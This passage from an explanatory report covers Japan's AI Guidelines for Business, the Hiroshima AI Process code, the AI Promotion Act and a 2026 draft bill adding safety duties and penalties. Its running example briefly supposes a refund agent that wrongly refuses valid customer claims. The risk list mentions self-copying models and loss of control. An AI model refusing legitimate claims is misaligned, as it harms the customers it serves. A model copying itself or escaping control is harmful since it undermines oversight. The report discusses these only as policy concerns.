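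After the launch, the retailer runs the cycle. It might set a goal of at most 30 wrong refunds a month, find that the agent still makes 45, and have B adjust the checks. If A then replaces the model, or a new law on consumer refunds comes into force, the retailer returns to the risk analysis, because its trial results no longer apply to the system it is running.

### What versions 1.1 and 1.2 changed

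The ministries call the Guidelines a "living document". METI official 永野 (2025) said in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向* that they update it about once or twice a year, without a fixed schedule. Version 1.1 came out in March 2025. According to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025), its appendix has an updated account of AI risks, including energy use, and new advice on contracts. The advice covers different types of AI contract and how to divide risk when several companies contribute to one service, as A, B and the retailer do.

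Version 1.2 was mainly a response to AI agents and physical AI, and it gives each a definition:

- An AI agent is an AI system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". A footnote adds that a certain degree of autonomy is enough, so the refund agent still qualifies when the retailer caps its payments.
- Physical AI takes in information through sensors, processes it with an AI model, works out how to achieve an objective set by people, and acts on this without human intervention.

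The March 2026 draft's definition of physical AI required the system to act on the physical world, for example by moving or handling things. The final definition, at least in the ministries' provisional English translation, requires sensors but doesn't mention physical action. Read literally, it would include software that reads a warehouse thermometer and orders stock, and exclude a robot that waits for a person's approval before each movement. Excluding the robot is particularly awkward because the ministries recommend human judgement as a safeguard for physical AI. The examples in the appendix, such as self-driving systems and mobile robots, are a better guide for companies.

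Version 1.2 only briefly covers "agentic AI", in which several agents work together. A footnote to the definitions explains the term, and according to the ministries' slides on the draft, the appendix was to mention only that agentic AI may amplify risks. The ministries planned to add a full definition and specific risks in a later year. The gap is significant because a retailer could already connect its refund agent to other agents for stock and fraud checks, and one agent's error could then pass to the next.

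The ministries also made smaller changes. They moved discriminatory output from the technical risks to the societal ones, because deciding whether an output discriminates requires legal and ethical judgement. They defined "training" as the process that sets a model's parameters, so instructions in a prompt don't count as training. They also recognised that the Guidelines had become long for small companies and local governments. METI drafted a handbook for beginners, and MIC prepared a simple chatbot that finds the relevant passages. The chatbot works in several languages, including English, but by the summer of 2026 METI had not released the handbook in English.

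### The Hiroshima AI Process

The Guidelines are also the main way that G7 commitments on AI reach Japanese companies. After its May 2023 summit, the G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process to work on international rules for generative AI. In October 2023 it issued 11 principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including leading foundation models and generative AI. In December it adopted a set of principles for "all AI actors", which consists of the original 11, to be applied where relevant and appropriate, and a twelfth on trustworthy use and digital literacy.

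The code turns each of the 11 principles into actions, many of which only a developer could carry out. Under the code, developers should test a system before release, using both their own testers and outside ones. The tests should cover whether the system could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether a model could copy itself or train other models. Developers should also publish reports on significant new releases, share information about incidents, protect model weights from theft, and find ways to mark AI-generated content where feasible. The ten common principles are less specific and don't cover weapons or self-copying.

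The ministries reproduce both documents in the main text of version 1.2. The principles for all AI actors follow the ten common principles in Part 2, and the code is in Part 3, for AI developers. Who is supposed to follow them has changed between versions:

| Version | Hiroshima principles in Part 2 | Code of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | Businesses involved in advanced AI systems | Developers of advanced AI systems, in an appendix section on matters "to be observed" |
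| 1.2 | Businesses involved in any AI system | Developers of advanced AI systems, who are "encouraged to refer to" it |

The wider scope in version 1.2 changes less than it seems to. The principles still concern the design, provision and use of advanced AI systems, and the text states that only developers can apply some of them. The ministries' outline of version 1.2 still labels that part as for businesses involved in advanced AI. A factory that uses a small model to spot scratched parts would find little to do there beyond the ten common principles. In the refund example, A's model is probably an advanced AI system, so A should consult the code. B and the retailer would apply the principles that suit their roles, such as watching for misuse and reporting incidents.

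Since February 2025, developers of advanced AI systems have been able to report on how they follow the code through a voluntary framework agreed by the G7. The OECD runs the framework and publishes the reports on its website. The Guidelines say that developers who follow the code are expected to take part. As of March 2026, 25 organisations had submitted reports, and nine of them (36 percent) were Japanese companies. That is a large share for one country, which suggests that the government's promotion of the framework has had some effect at home.

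Customers and researchers can use the reports to compare how each organisation says it handles risk with other organisations' statements and with later events. But the organisations assess themselves, so a report doesn't establish that the tests took place as described or that the system is safe. The number of reports also doesn't show what share of developers follow the code, because there is no agreed count of developers who ought to report, and a developer that doesn't report may still follow it. According to MIC and METI, participants found that reporting improved coordination between teams, let them compare their governance with international standards, and made responsibilities and spending on risk clearer. These benefits are internal and don't show that reporting has reduced harm to anyone outside the organisations.

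## Whether voluntary rules are enough

Companies that ignore the AI Guidelines for Business face no fine. The government chose this arrangement after considering stricter ones. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024), written for a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in February 2024, discusses legal rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models of the time. In May, the government's AI strategy team (2024) presented a paper with sections on when binding law should apply and on developers of high-risk AI.

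By February 2025, Japan's policy had changed direction. An expert group under the Cabinet Office published an interim report, and CSIS (2025), a think tank in Washington, wrote that Japan was "hitting the brakes on the race to regulate AI". The interim report's main proposals reappeared in the AI Promotion Act three months later.

### The case for soft law

The expert group, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, wanted to promote innovation and deal with risks through a suitable mix of existing laws and guidelines. One reason for relying on guidelines is that legislation is slow and AI changes quickly. Thresholds based on computing power are a good example. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, while California and some other US states draw the line for frontier models at 10²⁶. Suppose that the computing power needed for a given ability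 halves every year (an invented rate). A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would then need only a tenth of that after a little over three years:

$$10^{26}\times 2^{-t}=10^{25}\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\log_2 10\approx 3.3\text{ years}$$

A law with the higher threshold would by then miss new models that are just as capable as those it was written for.

But parliament can impose a lasting duty in law and let ministers set the threshold by order. Issuing guidance quickly can also leave too little time for consultation. The Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the draft of the second AI Basic Plan, and that it had rushed an earlier guideline in a similar way. The federation asked for about a month. Defenders of soft law can reply that ministries could consult for longer, and that a threshold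 which ministers keep changing is hard on companies too. Still, the speed of AI development is a much stronger reason to keep technical detail out of statutes than to have no binding duties at all.

The government also worries that detailed duties would discourage companies from developing and using AI, when Japan already does little of either. Compliance has fixed costs, which burden small firms most. If a set of reports costs 20 million yen a year, a start-up with sales of 200 million yen spends 10 percent of its revenue on them, while a company with sales of 1 trillion yen spends 0.002 percent.

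However, the Cabinet Office cites public anxiety about AI, along with slow development and use, as a reason for the AI Promotion Act. If people avoid AI because they don't trust it, enforced rules could increase its use. AIST started its quality guideline because of a similar lack of trust among customers. But a rule earns trust only if it checks something that matters, and paperwork requirements may not. The worry about innovation is therefore a good argument for keeping duties few and narrow, but a weak argument against imposing them on the few very large developers who can easily afford to comply.

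Companies know their own systems better than officials do, so it seems sensible to give them goals and let them choose the means. The retailer with the refund agent can judge better than any ministry where to set the agent's cap. But a company also needs a reason to act on what it knows. The retailer pays for wrong refunds itself, so it will probably try to prevent them, but its customers bear the loss when the agent refuses a valid claim. Similarly, a developer whose model helps somebody attack a hospital's network may bear very little of the hospital's loss.

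Contracts, lawsuits and a damaged reputation can return some of these costs to the company. They work best when harms are common and easy to trace, and badly when a rare disaster costs more than the company could pay or nobody can show which model the attacker used. Anthropic Japan, the Japanese arm of the US developer of Claude, told a government working group in November 2026 that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient". Its view deserves some weight because the duties it supported would apply to Anthropic, although a developer that already does such work would also benefit if the law made its rivals do it.

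### The AI Promotion Act

Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), has 28 articles and no penalties. Most of them concern the government's own work, such as the AI Basic Plan and the ministers' headquarters. A few matter directly for companies and research bodies:

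- Article 3 lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement among the possible results of improper AI use, and calls for transparency.
- Article 6 asks research institutes, including agencies like AIST, to do AI research, spread the results and cooperate with government measures.
- Article 7 asks businesses to make active use of AI. It also states that they "must cooperate" with national and local measures.
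- Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms.
- Article 16 has the government collect information, analyse cases in which improper AI use has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice based on the results.

"Must cooperate" sounds strict, but the Act doesn't define cooperation, and officials have no order or fine to use against a company that refuses.

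The guideline under Article 13 adds little for a company that already follows the AI Guidelines for Business. The Cabinet Office's outline draft has almost the same ten principles, with "AI literacy" in place of education, and the same risk-based and agile approach. The main difference is that the draft also covers research institutes, national and local government, and ordinary citizens, whom it asks to use AI responsibly. Businesses and research institutes share one short list, which includes sufficient safety, transparency, keeping services running, and consideration for people with a stake in the data.

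Article 16 has turned out to be the weak point. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office convened a working group on the legal framework for AI. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a member said at its first meeting that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas and not in others. Another doubted whether officials could use the article when harm was only likely, since it refers to infringements that have already happened. Members also pointed out that industry-specific laws mostly cover the use of AI, leaving model development and testing without rules.

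The working group's draft outline of 18 November recorded that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. According to 日本時事新聞, the outline names neither the companies nor the inquiries. This is direct evidence that voluntary compliance has failed at least sometimes, and it comes from a government with strong reason to want its own Act to work. The outline doesn't give a failure rate, though, and two refusals among 200 requests would be much weaker evidence against voluntary rules than two among four.

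Compliance with the AI Guidelines for Business is even harder to measure. The Guidelines let a company accept a risk, so a missing safeguard doesn't prove that the company ignored them. A survey could count the firms that know the Guidelines or have filled in the checklist. To learn whether the Guidelines changed anything, researchers would also have to look at what those firms did differently afterwards, preferably compared with similar firms that had never read them.

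### How non-binding text gains force

A contract can turn guidance into an obligation. Suppose the retailer's contract requires company B, which built the refund service, to log every refund as the Guidelines suggest. If B keeps no logs, the retailer can claim for breach of contract, even though B has broken no government rule. A clause that B "shall respect the Guidelines" would help much less, since B could argue that it had considered logging and decided against it. The contract should therefore specify what B must record and how long it must keep the records. But a small retailer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large foreign developer.

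The state has more bargaining power as a buyer. It revised its guideline on AI procurement in June 2026. In the second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office treats government purchases as a way to make AI in Japan more trustworthy and transparent. If a ministry requires a safeguard in a tender, suppliers have a commercial reason to build it, and they may then sell the same product to private customers. Companies that don't sell to the state don't have this incentive.

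Civil liability can apply even without a contract. Under Japan's Civil Code, a person who negligently infringes another's rights owes damages, and courts ask, roughly, whether that person could have foreseen and avoided the harm. METI published a guide to civil liability for AI in 2026, but courts decide the cases. A judge could treat the AI Guidelines for Business as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Following the guidelines only partway can also hurt a company. If the retailer writes in its worksheet that the agent may refuse valid claims but does nothing about it, a customer's lawyer has written proof that the retailer foresaw the problem.

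AI agents make liability less certain. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026) gives examples of an agent that buys something its user didn't want or fails to cancel a hotel booking. Current law doesn't make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer should pay. A panel of 12 experts led by Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, began work on the question on 24 November 2026. 日本時事新聞 reported that the panel is also discussing how much of the work reserved by law for licensed professionals AI may do. The panel planned to meet again on 3 December and to settle its basic approach by the end of the year. Until it reports, which may be as early as June 2027, companies that already use agents will have to divide the risk by contract.

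Existing statutes already bind companies whatever the guidelines recommend. The law on personal data is probably the most important for AI, and parliament amended it in 2026. The Personal Information Protection Commission's secretariat (2026), in a paper on the implementing rules, explains that companies now generally need a person's consent before they pass on personal data or collect sensitive data such as medical history. The amended law makes an exception for producing statistics, which can include training AI, on several conditions:

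- The finished model or statistics must no longer correspond to particular people.
- The companies publish who they are and what they intend to make. If one supplies data to another, they also agree in writing that this is the only purpose.
- The recipient may not use the data for anything else or pass them on outside the exception. It must also prevent anyone from reconstructing the originals, and delete data that it no longer needs.

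Under this exception, the retailer could give old refund messages to company A for training without asking every customer. It would have to remove high-risk details that the training doesn't need, unless this is technically difficult. If the retailer instead hires company B to process the messages, the amended law forbids B from using them for anything else, such as improving a product for other clients. The commission was still working on the detailed rules in October 2026. The amendment loosens one restriction and tightens another, so it doesn't fit neatly into a division between strict law and lenient guidance.

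### The bill outlined in November 2026

In July the cabinet promised to review the AI Promotion Act, but it did not promise penalties. The idea of penalties came from the working group, which first met on 28 October. Shishido also chairs this group, and its seven members include Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai, who worked on the 2024 draft for the ruling party. The others include the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

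At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials divided AI by performance and by type of risk. They saw a strong need for binding law only where a system above a certain performance level poses one of a few specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover everything else. The AI Guidelines for Business would therefore remain the main guidance for most companies.

The draft outline of 18 November has more detail:

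| Matter | AI Promotion Act today | Draft outline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No specific duty | Providers must take measures against AI risks |
| Reporting | General duty to cooperate | Providers must report serious harm and answer official demands for information |
| State powers | Guidance and advice | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | None | For breaking a reporting duty or an order |
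| AISI | Not mentioned | A larger role, with a basis in law |

The risks are cyberattacks, terrorism using chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. The new duties would cover AI service providers whose systems are capable enough to play a central part in such harm and have "a certain degree" of use in Japan. They would explicitly apply to foreign providers too. The working group would consider exempting specialised systems with little potential for harm, and it advised caution about putting the same duties on companies that only build a regulated model into their own service.

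In the refund example, company A would be covered if its model is powerful enough, while B and the retailer probably would not. A company that fine-tunes A's model is a harder case, because further training can weaken the safeguards A built in. A developer that uses a dangerous model only internally might also not be covered, since it provides no service to anyone. The draft outline sets no performance threshold, so no company can yet be sure that it is covered. One of the members had already warned that companies hold back when they cannot tell whether a rule applies to them.

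The penalties are "indirect". A provider that neglected safety would be punished only for then withholding a report or defying the authorities. The draft is slightly inconsistent about what counts as defiance. Its list of legal provisions ties penalties to orders, while its explanation also mentions ignored recommendations. Either way, a careless provider could wait until officials intervene, obey them promptly and avoid any penalty. The government could reduce this weakness by intervening early, since the working group wants officials to be able to collect information when serious harm is likely but has not yet occurred.

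Six companies gave their views on 11 November, and the draft outline includes much of what the published submissions asked for. It contains commitments to fit in with foreign rules, protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate reports. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the rules to cover services run from abroad, because otherwise only domestic firms would bear the burden. Google asked the government not to impose duties before release and to limit incident reports to cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. The general safety duty could still require work before release, depending on how officials write it. Anthropic Japan wanted reports under the Hiroshima AI Process to count towards any legal reporting duty, which would give that voluntary scheme some legal effect.

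On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented an outline of the bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) describes stronger state powers, penalties, and a duty on providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. A Kyodo report, relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), says the rules would cover companies that develop and operate high-performance AI, and also mentions a duty to report serious accidents. "Develop and operate" could be broader than "provide", but this can't be confirmed without the text of the bill.

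*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen for companies that disobey orders, on-site inspections, and up to a year in prison for individuals. These figures are uncertain because they appear in neither Jiji's report nor the draft outline of 18 November, which left the type and size of the penalties open. If they are right, the fine would be small for a large developer. A company with annual worldwide sales of 3 trillion yen would pay at most about 0.003 percent of them, whereas the EU's maximum of 3 percent would be 90 billion yen. The orders, the publicity and the threat of prison would matter more to such a company than the fine.

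As of 27 November, the government had an outline but had not yet finalised the bill or submitted it to parliament. It had earlier planned to publish its overall reform by the end of the year, according to another Kyodo report relayed by IT之家. Until parliament passes an amendment, the Act of 2025 applies unchanged.

### Foreign developers and the meeting in France

Many of the companies likely to be regulated are American, and those without staff or assets in Japan may be able to ignore a Japanese government order. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to regulate because officials may not know who made them. Members of the working group raised both problems, which give Japan a practical reason to seek agreement with other governments.

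Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi joined a French-hosted meeting on AI security online on 9 November 2026. She warned of cyberattacks and loss of control, called international cooperation essential, and repeated Japan's wish to host an AI summit soon, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). The next day, the minister for AI strategy said Takaichi had also told the meeting that Japan would review the AI Promotion Act and related systems.

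It is less clear what Japan agreed to. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reports that Takaichi did not sign the final document. Jiji does not mention whether she signed or refused, so the claim rests on one news site and is unconfirmed. Even if she did not sign, that would not show that Japan opposes binding rules, because its own officials proposed orders backed by penalties two days after the meeting.
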